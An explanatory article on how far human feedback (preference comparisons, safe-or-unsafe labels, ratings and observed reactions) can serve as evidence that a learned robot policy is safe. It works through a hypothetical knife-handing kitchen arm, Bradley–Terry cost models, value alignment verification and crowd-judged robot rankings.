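# Human Feedback and Observed Reactions as Safety Evidence for Robot Behaviour

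## What would count as evidence that a robot behaves safely

Human feedback on robots is a record of how people respond to what a robot does, including which of two movements they prefer, how risky a recorded movement looks to them, when they press the stop button, and whether they wince. Developers use these responses to train robots and, increasingly, to argue that a robot is safe. How well the responses support that argument depends on the meaning of "safe", which people in the field use in at least three ways.

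This question has become practical because fewer robots now follow programs that an engineer wrote line by line. Engineers can instead give a robot a goal and let it find the movements, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published trials of its humanoid robots in 30 homes where they had had no training. The robots completed 56% of trials of chores such as folding towels and making beds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That figure does not measure what the robots bumped into on the way, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, states that success at the task does not by itself establish safety.

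### Learned policies, and why rules run out

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. Mathematically, it is a function from states to actions. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives a household robot as one example. Its policy takes in sensor readings and camera images, and its actions can be as fine as a command to one joint's motor or as coarse as "pick up this object". One recorded run of a policy from start to finish is called a rollout, or trajectory. A robot can learn its policy by imitating demonstrations or through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and a numerical reward marks the better ones.

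The example from here on is a robot arm in a home kitchen that has learned in this way to hand a person tools such as ladles, peelers and a chef's knife. The arm has two faults. It sometimes presents the knife with the blade towards the receiving hand, which anyone in the room can see. Its grip also slips once in many thousand handovers, and the knife falls. Nothing in the arm's movements between slips shows this weakness.

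The arm is hypothetical, but laboratories have similar ones. In *Intent-Handover*, Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues (2025) had an industrial arm pass everyday objects, including knives and scissors, to 30 people who asked for them aloud.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why rules for robot safety are hard to write down. Some surroundings are hard to model. For example, nobody has a good formula for how a surgical robot should press on soft tissue. Some policies are opaque, so even their developers may not know which camera images will make a robot drop what it is holding. People's tolerances also differ, so a drone passing at a speed that one person accepts may alarm another.

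Rules that look obvious can also depend on the task. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) points out that people like to receive sharp objects by the handle, so a robot handing over a knife should hold it by the blade, even though "never grip a blade" sounds like a sensible rule. Other dangers depend on facts that a camera may not show. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI models that control robots, includes a laboratory scene with a bottle of bleach and a variant in which the bottle holds Tris base, a common buffer ingredient. The robot's arm could move in the same way in both scenes.

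Traditional safety engineering avoided most of this by fencing robots off from people. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, explain that engineers then only had to show that the barrier worked, which is much easier than showing that the robot is safe. Guidance for robots that share a workspace with people assumes that the hardware, software and task are final before the assessment, and that assessors can foresee every hazardous condition. A robot that learns new tasks from its users fits neither assumption. A safe demonstration also doesn't guarantee that the robot's copy will be safe. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstrator, but ended up moving its hand quite differently because its hand and grip differed from the human's. Even if a cook demonstrates a handover perfectly,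 the kitchen arm's own version will still need checking.

### Hazard, harm and risk

This section uses safety engineers' settled definitions. The most general come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a blade pointing at a hand. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

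The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. The last factor matters a good deal for the kitchen arm. Suppose it offers the knife blade-first once in 100 handovers, and people notice and hold back 99 times out of 100. They then reach for a blade once in 10,000 handovers. If the arm's grip also slips and drops a knife once in 10,000 handovers, with no time for anyone to hold back, that rarer fault endangers people as often as the one they usually notice.

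Data on injury severity are limited. Kirschner (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, notes that researchers know less about injuries from edged and pointed tools than about those from blunt impacts. The paper provides some first data, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, from dropping such tools on pig claws and chicken drumsticks as stand-ins for a human hand.

Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. A safe robot can therefore still pose some risk. ISO/IEC note that the general public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so when a questionnaire uses the word, respondents and engineers may be answering different questions.

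### Safety evidence and the safety case

Safety evidence, as the term is used here, means an observation or proof that changes how far one should believe a stated safety claim. The word "changes" carries most of the weight. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter safety arguments, makes it a requirement that evidence discriminate between a claim and its negation. Merely fitting the claim is not enough. In the notation of probability, with C for the claim and E for the evidence:

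odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

If E is about as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the fraction is close to 1 and we learn almost nothing from E. This is easy to overlook when everyone already believed the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that confidence can be high after the evidence simply because it was high before.

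The same trial can be strong evidence for one safety claim and very weak evidence for another. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 30 people took part in 20 handovers each, 600 in all. Suppose the kitchen arm completed a trial of that size with nothing going wrong, and that the handovers were independent of one another. If the arm presented the blade first in one handover out of 20, the chance of this result would be less than one in a trillion, so the trial would all but rule out that fault. But if the grip slipped once in 10,000 handovers, the chance of 600 without a slip would be about 94%. Someone who had thought this fault and a perfect grip equally likely would therefore raise their probability of a perfect grip only from 50% to 51.5%.

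Evidence of this sort feeds into a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Human responses are only ever part of a safety case. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report what six British regulatory and assurance bodies expect for autonomous inspection robots, including systematic hazard analysis, simulation, physical tests, and proof that human operators can step in.

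### Three claims that come apart

When someone says that people "found the robot safe", the statement could support any of these claims:

- **Approval:** people judge the behaviour to be good, or better than an alternative.
- **Perceived safety:** people feel safe near the robot, whatever the real risk.
- **Low harm:** the behaviour seldom injures anyone or damages anything.

It would be convenient if they travelled together. They often do not.

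People can feel safe around a robot without thinking highly of how it behaves. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), a wheeled robot handed objects to people on the move. Every participant felt safe, but they rated naturalness and competence lowest and showed no clear preference between handover styles when asked directly.

Zhang and colleagues switched off two parts of their system separately and found that leaving free the part of the object the person wanted to hold raised trust, while keeping the gripper away from the person's hand raised perceived safety. An arm that leaves the handle free but comes too close to the person's fingers might well earn approval and still make people uneasy.

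People can feel unsafe around a robot that does little harm, such as a delivery robot on a narrow pavement. *Robots in the City* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 of 25 respondents explained their safety judgements. One man in his twenties felt that a robot on a very narrow road was blocking the way, so it did not feel safe. A woman in her fifties said that humanoid robots were not familiar yet. Neither described an injury. Other respondents worried about collisions and malfunctions, so not all of the unease can be put down to unfamiliarity, but the survey answers alone are not enough to tell which worries were well founded.

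Developers should worry most when people approve of a robot and feel safe around it but the risk of harm isn't low. In a cooking study in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a robot arm holding a sharp knife turned the blade away whenever a person approached. Participants consistently rated it as safe and appropriate, and one credited the way it seemed aware of the person's movements and adjusted the knife in response. Their ratings were a reasonable response to how the robot handled the blade, but they aren't evidence that its grip was safe, because participants couldn't see how reliable the grip was. If the same arm had a gripper that failed once in 10,000 handovers, the ratings would almost certainly be the same.

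Perceived safety still matters in its own right. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress that operators face to the minimum possible, and it also forbids a machine to drop a piece that it is holding. The kitchen arm could break either requirement while meeting the other. Eder and colleagues add that people may never use a system that does no harm if nobody can assure them of this beforehand. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while social and ethical questions, including perceived safety, get less attention.

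### The signals people give

Metz and colleagues describe an existing distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as facial expressions or remarks not aimed at the robot. For safety, it helps to be more specific about who responds and when.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | Asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (a preference judgement that one of two behaviours is better) | A viewer of two rollouts | Afterwards, usually from recordings | Yes |
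| Rating | A viewer or a participant | After one rollout or a few | Yes |
| Stop label (a mark on the moment a rollout became unsafe in someone's eyes) | An observer | During the rollout, or later on the recording | Yes |
| Questionnaire | Someone who has just dealt with the robot | After a session | Yes |
| Pain report | A volunteer under controlled pressure or impact | When contact starts to hurt | Yes |
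| Observed reaction (a grimace, a step back, a remark) | Anyone nearby, bystanders included | During the behaviour | No |
| Incident report | A user, bystander, employer or manufacturer | After an accident or close call in real use | Not by an experimenter, though the law may require it |

Comparisons have the most developed mathematical methods, chiefly the Bradley–Terry model, which converts many pairwise choices into a score for each behaviour. Ratings are simpler to use. For *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025), 17 people watched videos of robot trajectories and filled in an anonymous form. Feldman and colleagues asked even less of their observers, who only had to end a rollout when it looked unsafe.

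Unlike everything above them in the table, incident reports start from harm or a near miss, so they arrive late. A European Parliament summary of the machinery rules lists known accidents, serious near misses and at least four years of data on damage to health among the information relevant to deciding which kinds of machine are high-risk.

The person's situation matters as much as the form of their answer. Someone watching a recording is in no danger and can rewind, but the person at the kitchen counter sees the movement only once, with a hand in the robot's path.

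### Misses, false alarms and validity

Two numbers describe how well people or automatic detectors identify unsafe behaviour. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases they fail to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases they flag as unsafe.

Suppose a viewer watches 1,000 recorded handovers by the kitchen arm, 20 of them blade-first. The viewer flags 18 of those 20, and also 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The miss rate is 2 in 20, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Only 18 of the 67 flags point to a real problem, because safe handovers greatly outnumber unsafe ones. Both rates need to be reported, since a viewer who flagged every handover would have a miss rate of 0% but a false alarm rate of 100%.

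Both rates also require someone to know which cases were truly unsafe, and studies differ in how this is determined. Feldman and colleagues build a warning system and define its miss rate as the probability that it gives no warning when the human observer would have objected. This definition is reasonable where safety is partly a matter of taste, but it leaves out any hazard that the observer never objects to. For the kitchen arm, such a system could have an excellent miss rate and still be unable to detect a weak grip.

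This is a problem of validity, which is whether a measure tracks what its users take it to measure. Validity always depends on the use. *Bot Appétit!* (2025) mentions a 12-item Perceived Danger scale that its developers validated as a measure of perceived rather than actual danger. The same paper summarises a study of how dangerous kitchen objects seem in different hands. People generally judged the objects more dangerous when a collaborative robot used them, but sharp objects seemed more dangerous with a human, and fragile ones riskier with the robot. Those judgements might match the real pattern of accidents, but checking that would require accident counts.

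Feelings also shift for reasons that have little to do with the machine. In simulated rescues, *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that positive emotions and predictable robot behaviour raised perceived safety, and that people playing the casualty felt less safe with repeated exposure. That decline is good evidence of how casualties feel, but reading it as a rising injury rate would be an error of validity, as would treating contented faces around the kitchen arm as proof of a firm grip. If the arm's grip slips once in 10,000 handovers, a developer would need to run about 30,000 handovers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one slip.

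## What comparisons between behaviours can prove in theory

Running 30,000 handovers takes a long time, so a developer may prefer to start with something quicker, such as filming a few hundred runs, showing them to people in pairs and asking which run in each pair is better. A simple formula turns the answers into a numerical score for every run, including runs that nobody compared, but it doesn't establish what the score means. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, groups the methods by the claim behind their scores and puts human preference in a separate category from progress on the task. People's verdicts also serve as training data for cheaper automatic checkers, so a developer who reads too much into the verdicts will build the same mistake into the checkers.

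### From choices to costs

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each run has some positive strength S, and that the chance of run 1 beating run 2 is its share of their combined strength:

P(run 1 preferred) = S1 / (S1 + S2)

For safety it is more convenient to work with costs, where a higher number stands for a more unsafe run. Let a run with cost C have strength e^(−C), so that strength falls as cost rises. Putting this into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by e^(−C1) gives:

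P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C2 − C1)))

This is the logistic function of the gap C2 − C1. When the gap is 0, the result is 50%. If C1 is 1 lower than C2, people should prefer run 1 73% of the time, and if it is 2 lower, 88% of the time. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of preferring run 1 by about 2.7.

Developers use the formula backwards, to infer costs from people's choices. If 100 viewers compare two handovers by the kitchen arm and 73 prefer the one that ends with the handle towards the person, the cost gap that fits best is about 1. With thousands of pairs, a computer searches for the costs that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It usually does this by training a neural network that assigns a cost to each moment of a run, based on what the robot senses and does, and adds up those costs. The network can therefore also score runs that nobody has watched.

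The formula uses only the difference between two costs. If three handovers have costs of 0, 1 and 3, adding 100 to each leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank behaviours, but they can never establish that the best one is safe. Viewers comparing three harmless handovers could give the same answers as viewers comparing three blade-first handovers at different speeds, and in both cases the favourite would get the lowest cost.

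The unit of cost also depends on the viewers. The model in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) multiplies the gap in cost by a factor that represents how consistently people choose. From the choices alone, we can't distinguish a large gap judged by careless viewers from a small gap judged by careful ones. One unit is therefore the difference on which 73% of these particular viewers agree, and nothing ties it to a number of injuries.

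### Fixing the level with a safe-or-unsafe label

To find out whether the best run is safe enough, a developer has to ask people something besides which run is better. The simplest addition is to ask of each run whether it was safe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, fit the answer into the same model. Imagine a run that lies exactly on the boundary of what is acceptable, and set its cost to 0. Someone who labels a run safe is in effect preferring it to this imaginary run, so:

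P(run gets a "safe" label) = 1 / (1 + e^C)

A run with a cost of −2 should get a safe label 88% of the time, and a run with a cost of 2 only 12% of the time. The level of the costs now matters, because adding 100 to every cost would imply that people almost never label a run safe, which would clearly contradict the labels.

The labellers still set the level, and they can base it only on what they could see. If they label every handle-first handover by the kitchen arm as safe, the model will put all those runs well below 0, even those where the grip was weak.

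### Rare runs with very high costs

Even if every comparison and label is correct, a developer can still badly misjudge a policy. In safe reinforcement learning, the goal is usually to find the policy with the most reward among those whose average cost per run stays within a limit. That average depends on how large the costs are, which a ranking does not show.

An early, clumsier version of the kitchen arm does 100 handovers. In 95 of them nothing goes wrong, and the true cost is 0. In the other 5 the arm drops the knife, lurches after it and pulls a pan off the stove, for a true cost of 40 each time. The average is 5 × 40 / 100 = 2, which breaks a limit of 1. If the learned cost of each bad run is 10 instead of 40, the ranking is the same and every run is still on the correct side of the limit, so the safe and unsafe labels still fit. But the average is now 0.5, so the policy passes.

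Once everyone agrees that one run is worse than another, more comparisons add almost no information about how much worse it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who compare a run of cost 0 with a run of cost 10 should prefer the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the worse run has a cost of 40, this should happen less than once in a hundred million billion comparisons. Telling 10 from 40 would therefore take tens of thousands of comparisons of such pairs, and the few wrong answers would have to come from real doubt about which run is worse. In practice, they would mostly come from people clicking the wrong button.

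Li and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation in safety problems. True costs tend to be heavy-tailed (a few runs cost far more than the rest) because one accident leads to others. A navigation robot that has just hit an obstacle, for example, is likely to be in trouble for a while. The standard Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric spread of costs. When they scored 5,000 simulated runs, the standard model's average cost was below the safety limit, although the true average was above it.

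Li and colleagues' correction is a margin they call a dead zone. Ordinary training only requires an unsafe run to have a cost above 0. The dead zone replaces the cost C with C − δ, where δ is some positive number, for runs that people labelled unsafe. Training then treats such a run as clearly unsafe only once its cost is well above δ. They prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe run ends up with a higher learned cost than it would have without the dead zone, so the upper tail of the costs becomes heavier.

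The proof supports a weaker claim than the phrase "heavier tail" might suggest. It treats each unsafe run separately and assumes that only the safe-or-unsafe labels affect the run's cost. Under those conditions, the same step-by-step argument also shows that the dead zone adds less than δ to the cost of any run. This limit is the same whether the run ended in a nick or a severed tendon. With δ at 1, the setting that did best in the paper's tests, the learned cost of 10 in the kitchen example would rise to less than 11 and the average to less than 0.55, so the clumsy arm would still pass.

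During later training, the method also adjusts δ by comparing the share of runs that the model marks as unsafe with the share that labellers marked as unsafe. In the kitchen example both shares are 5%, so the comparison would not change δ.

The method still did well on benchmarks. Li and colleagues used six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments. In three of them, a body has to run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit, and each moment above the limit adds 1 to the cost. In the other three, a small robot has to reach a spot, push a box or press a button, and each collision adds 1. The table gives the average true cost per run at the end of training.

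| Task | Limit | Trained on the true costs | Standard Bradley–Terry model | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal (reaching a spot) | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push (pushing a box) | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button (pressing a button) | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

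The standard model led to policies that broke the limit in five of the six tasks. In Button, the most instructive case, the learned average cost was −0.51, just inside the boundary, while the true average was more than 10 above the limit. Yet the standard model predicted people's answers slightly more accurately than the corrected model (82% against 80%), so a developer who compared the two on accuracy would have chosen the one that led to more collisions.

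The dead zone accounts for only part of the result. The full method used 18,000 labelled queries from an existing set of runs and 2,000 more from runs of the policy in training. Without those 2,000, the average cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above the limit. So labels from one policy's runs did not fully carry over to the next policy, which matters for any robot that receives updates. Caution also reduced reward. On Push, the corrected policy earned about a third less than one trained on the true costs.

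A developer could instead keep the standard model and train with a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal, with limits of 18, 15 and 10 in place of 20. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than with the dead zone. The bigger obstacle is that choosing the stricter limit requires knowing how far the model underestimates the cost, which nobody knows outside a simulation. Learned costs can also be too high. A rival method called RLSF overestimated them so much that its policy on Button had an average cost of only 4.26 and earned a negative reward.

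A program labelled all of these runs using their true costs, with no human involved, and the method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. This is a common and sensible way to test an algorithm, but it means the results are evidence only about the mathematics. The limits are also far looser than a household would accept, since a policy can average 40 collisions per 1,000-step run and still satisfy the limit for Button. For a real kitchen, information about severity would have to come from a source other than comparisons, such as Kirschner's measurements of the damage dropped tools do to flesh.

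### When labellers want different things

So far a "better" run has meant a safer one, but people who compare two handovers also care about speed and smoothness, and their preferences differ. Lin and Brown model this by splitting each labeller's score for a run into a personal part, such as a taste for fast or slow movement, and a shared part that subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe moment.

Combining the labellers' answers preserves their preference for safe runs if K is large enough. If the personal part adds or subtracts at most m per step, then better task performance over a run of L steps can make up for at most 2 × L × m. When K is larger than that, every labeller prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that, given unlimited data, a single model trained on everyone's answers will then also rank all safe runs above all unsafe ones.

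The condition is demanding. In one of the simulated tasks, the personal part is at most 1 per step and the compared clips are 64 steps long, so K would have to exceed 128. The experiment used 10, because larger penalties made it much harder for the simulated robots to explore. The learned model still scored safe runs higher than unsafe ones in that task, so it can favour safe behaviour even when the condition fails, but the proof does not guarantee this.

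The theorem also requires that labellers agree about what is unsafe. Suppose a blade-first handover is quicker than a handle-first one, and only one viewer in five notices the blade. The other four prefer the quicker handover. The Bradley–Terry model converts this split into a score gap of about 1.4 in favour of the blade-first handover, which doesn't show why the fifth viewer disagreed.

A second theorem shows that, with unlimited data, the learned ranking of runs exactly matches one group's ranking if that group supplies enough of the labels. This happens because the learned score ranks each run by the share of other runs it beats, averaged over all labellers (the Borda count in voting theory). More than half the labels is enough when two groups have directly opposite preferences, but with more complicated disagreements the guarantee may require almost all of them, for example more than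 99% with 100 runs. If most labellers are in a hurry, a kitchen arm trained on their answers may avoid the blade but still hand things over too fast for someone with arthritis.

To get around this, Lin and Brown replace the single score with a method that infers from each set of answers what kind of labeller gave them, then learns a separate behaviour, or skill, for each kind. A second policy solves new tasks only by switching between these skills. Since all the labellers dislike unsafe moments, every skill should avoid them, and so should any combination of skills.

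The method was tested in six simulated environments, where a ball had to stay out of forbidden areas or simulated animals had to keep to a speed limit. Programs with different goals and the same safety rule supplied the preferences, so again no people took part. Two versions of the method averaged 2% and 3% of the safety cost of a policy that ignored safety, and earned 92% and 93% of the task reward of a policy that knew the safety rule. Adding a single learned score to the task reward, with equal weights, gave 5% of the safety cost and 82% of the task reward.

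Another of the paper's comparisons is probably more useful for designing such a study. When the preferences concerned safety alone, the simple approach of adding a learned score reached about 1% of the cost and 104% of the reward. Asking people about safety separately, where possible, removes most of the problem that the more elaborate method was designed to solve.

Safety also declined first when the labels got worse. Randomly flipping a share of the answers raised the safety cost but left task reward almost unchanged, and using less preference data had a similar effect. A team that monitored only task reward could easily miss the decline in safety.

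### Asking the robot which run it prefers

After training, a developer could also ask the robot to compare behaviours, to check whether its goals match those of its users. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. Ideally, the test would be short, work on any robot, and fail every robot with the wrong goals.

Their definition starts from a person's reward function R, which gives a number to every state the robot can be in. The value of a policy from some state is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is ε-value aligned if, from every state, its value falls short of the best possible value by at most ε:

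V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε, for every state s

Exact alignment means that ε is 0. This standard is strict because it applies in every state, including those the robot reaches once in many thousand runs. It is also lenient, since it compares the policy only with the best one available to that robot in that environment. If the kitchen arm's gripper slips once in 10,000 handovers under any policy, the best available policy drops knives just as often, so an arm with this fault can still be exactly aligned.

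The robot has its own reward function, R′, which needn't equal R because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. R′ only needs to belong to the aligned reward set, which contains every reward function whose optimal policies are all optimal under R as well. Requiring all of them to be optimal under R excludes, for example, a reward function that is 0 everywhere, because it makes every behaviour optimal, including both perfect behaviour and stabbing the user.

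Preference questions can locate R′ if it is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. Say a handover by the kitchen arm has two features, the seconds it takes and the number of times the blade points at the hand. The person's penalties are 1 for each second and 50 for each time the blade points at the hand. The robot's corresponding penalties are p and q, which the tester doesn't know.

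The tester first asks the robot to choose between a 5-second handover with the handle first and a 2-second handover with the blade first. If it chooses the slower one, 5p is less than 2p + q, so q is greater than 3p. The tester then offers a 2-second and a 5-second handover, both with the handle first. If the robot chooses the quicker one, p is greater than 0. Each choice rules out all the values of p and q on one side of a straight line. As long as turning the knife round never takes more than 3 extra seconds, a robot that makes both choices will always turn it round, whether its q is 4 times p or 50 times.

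Brown and colleagues prove that preference questions are enough to verify exact alignment when a robot acts optimally under its own reward function and shares linear features with the person. In a small simulated world where a robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two questions were enough. If the tester picks questions at random, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required, because each answer tends to rule out a good part of the remaining possibilities.

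Another theorem extends the guarantee to many environments at once. It needs two specially built test environments where, in every ordinary state, the robot can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the person might give some state a reward of 0.7, and the tester might tolerate an error of 0.05. The robot should then stay in that state in the first environment, where α is 0.65, and gamble in the second, where α is 0.75. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.65 and 0.75.

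Doing this for all states together gives the robot's reward function to within the tolerance. If the tolerance is small enough, the robot is ε-value aligned in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions and their effects differ.

Even two test environments demand a lot of work. The tester must see the robot's choice in every state, and must build a world where a single action, taken from any state, leads to either a perfect handover or the worst possible accident, with probabilities the tester chooses. This is possible only in simulation, so the theorem holds only if the same reward function still governs the robot outside the simulation.

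Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can only watch which actions the robot takes, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment. A policy may choose its actions partly at random, so even a bad one might happen to choose correctly every time someone looks, just as an arm with a weak grip can complete 600 handovers without a slip. The tester cannot be certain, but can still gain statistical confidence by counting how often the robot chooses correctly.

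Developers have an advantage over outside testers because they can often read the probability that their policy gives to each action. If there were a finite list of states, they could settle the question by reading these probabilities in every state, but no such list exists for a robot that sees through a camera.

Brown and colleagues also tried shortcuts that check the robot's action in only a few informative states. By design, these never fail an aligned robot, but they can pass a misaligned one, which is the worse error for safety.

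### How the assumptions fare with a learned policy

The theorems are correct, so their usefulness for a real robot depends on whether their assumptions hold. One assumption is that the robot is rational, meaning that its actions are all optimal under some reward function. This alone excludes no policy, because every policy is optimal under a reward of 0 everywhere. The assumption becomes restrictive when the tester relies on the robot's answers to preference questions, because the answers and the behaviour must then come from the same reward function. A policy that learned by copying demonstrations may have no reward function to ask about, and a network that turns camera images into motor commands has no obvious way to choose between two videos.

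If the robot learned through reinforcement learning, the tester could examine the reward function from its training instead, but the resulting policy is rarely optimal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained on the true costs still ended slightly above the limit on Goal and Push. Their costs and limits were correct by definition, so testing only those would have revealed no fault.

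Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption, but argue that the features can be arbitrarily complex and can include the output of a deep neural network. Other researchers have built robots that detect when their features can't explain what a person wants and ask for help. Features that match imperfectly may still produce a useful test.

Experiments with camera-based policies suggest that finding the right features is hard. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) adjusted the policies of real robots to a user's wishes, such as holding a cup or fork by its handle. Ordinary preference learning brought little improvement and sometimes moved the robot's behaviour further from the user's wishes. RAPL, which uses people's feedback to adapt the robot's visual features, did significantly better.

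The remaining assumption is that the tester knows the person's reward function. If someone could write that function down for a kitchen robot, developers would have little need to collect comparisons. Brown and colleagues therefore also propose learning it from a person's preferences and building the test from the result. Learning it this way brings back the earlier difficulties with rare, severe runs and with labellers who want different things.

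The best tests were less accurate with real human preferences than with a program playing the human. In a driving simulator where a program played the human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of these had only six questions. In a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have scored around 50%, because the researchers had looked for a set of test cases that was about half aligned and half misaligned.

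Even the pilot's ground-truth labels were rough. The researchers marked a reward function as aligned if the best trajectory under it looked reasonable. They admit that this is unjustified, because it ignores states that a reasonable policy seldom reaches. The pilot also tested only reward functions, not learned policies.

Work on physical robots has also used less formal checks. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, discusses value alignment verification as background, but evaluates off-road robots by how closely their paths followed a human reference path and how much of each path lay on terrain the operator preferred. On a 3-mile outdoor trail, one robot needed two manual interventions. Measurements like these are easy to understand and come from a real machine, but they apply only to the paths tested.

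### Bounds instead of proofs

A developer who cannot prove alignment might settle for a bound on how badly a policy could score. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes a way to get one. The method samples many reward functions that are compatible with the preferences, drawing the more plausible ones more often, rather than choosing the single best fit. The developer then scores the policy under each. If 95% of the scores are above some number, that number is a 95% lower bound on the policy's performance. The paper gives such bounds for policies that play Atari video games. According to *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an earlier version of the work, these were the first bounds of this kind for imitation learning from complex images.

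Suppose the comparisons narrow the kitchen arm's penalty for a blade-first handover to between 10 and 90, with all values in that range equally plausible, and the arm makes this mistake in 1 of 100 filmed runs. The average penalty per run is then between 0.1 and 0.9, and the developer can be 95% confident that it is no more than 0.86.

That confidence concerns only how much people mind the blade, and it holds only if the features and the model of human choice are right. How often the arm makes the mistake is estimated separately, by counting mistakes in the filmed runs. If none of those runs contains a slip, slips add nothing to the penalty under any of the sampled reward functions, so the bound is the same whether the grip is firm or weak.

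## Ratings and rankings of recorded behaviour

Nearly all the tests described so far used programs in place of people. Several research groups have now collected real people's judgements on a large scale, and developers quote the resulting scores when they compare robots or self-driving cars. A score's value as evidence of safety depends mostly on what the raters were asked. Raters are most often asked which of two robots did better, and they can answer that without considering safety.

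### Side-by-side trials on real robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) ranked seven general-purpose policies, all run on the same model of robot arm, using judgements from evaluators at seven universities. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and does not tell the evaluator which they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, makes up a task, and runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, picks the better run by their own criteria, and writes down why.

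The project collected 612 of these comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, Atreya and colleagues had the evaluator also run and score the other five policies on the same task after each comparison, which made 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts in total. They ranked the policies by average progress score over all these runs and called this ranking the oracle. The paired comparisons reproduced the oracle more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. A version of the Bradley–Terry model that accounts for differences in task difficulty came closest to the oracle.

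"Oracle" is a strong word for this standard of comparison, because its scores also came from the evaluators, on the same tasks. The match therefore shows that a short round of judging can replace a long one, but it doesn't test the judgements against an independent measure, such as a count of broken objects.

In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator preferred a run that they had rated equal or lower on progress. The written comments help explain why. One evaluator preferred a policy that succeeded at the first try to one that dropped the object and had to pick it up again. Another preferred quick movements to sluggish ones. The ranking counts each preference as one win, although in the kitchen the first evaluator's reason would count in favour of safety and the second's could easily count against it, since a quick handover of a knife leaves less time to pull a hand away.

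The comments also describe hazards that the ranking leaves out. Atreya and colleagues had a language model summarise the evidence on each policy. The summary for the strongest policy lists collisions with cabinets and shelves among the common failures, and notes that the robot still moved when told to do absolutely nothing. Moving when told to keep still is a serious worry in a kitchen, but the policy ranked first because its rivals were worse at the tasks.

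New policies also have to pass a screening before they join the pool. A specially trained evaluator tries each one and steps in if it is about to damage the robot. This is sensible, but it means the ranking compares only policies that an evaluator has already found safe enough to run.

### Judging videos from a simulator

Trials on real robots are slow because somebody has to put the objects back after every run. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by turning videos of real robots into simulated scenes and running six policies in them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then made 8,749 double-blind comparisons between pairs of videos from 70 scenes. Both policies in a pair started from the same conditions with the same instruction.

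Before choosing a winner or declaring a tie, each worker had to describe in writing what the two robots did. Jangir and colleagues report that this made the judgements more accurate, though they give no figure for the improvement. To take part, workers had to judge at least 8 of 10 trial pairs correctly. The researchers chose trial pairs with obvious differences, so the quiz screens out people who aren't paying attention but doesn't test whether the rest would spot a subtle hazard.

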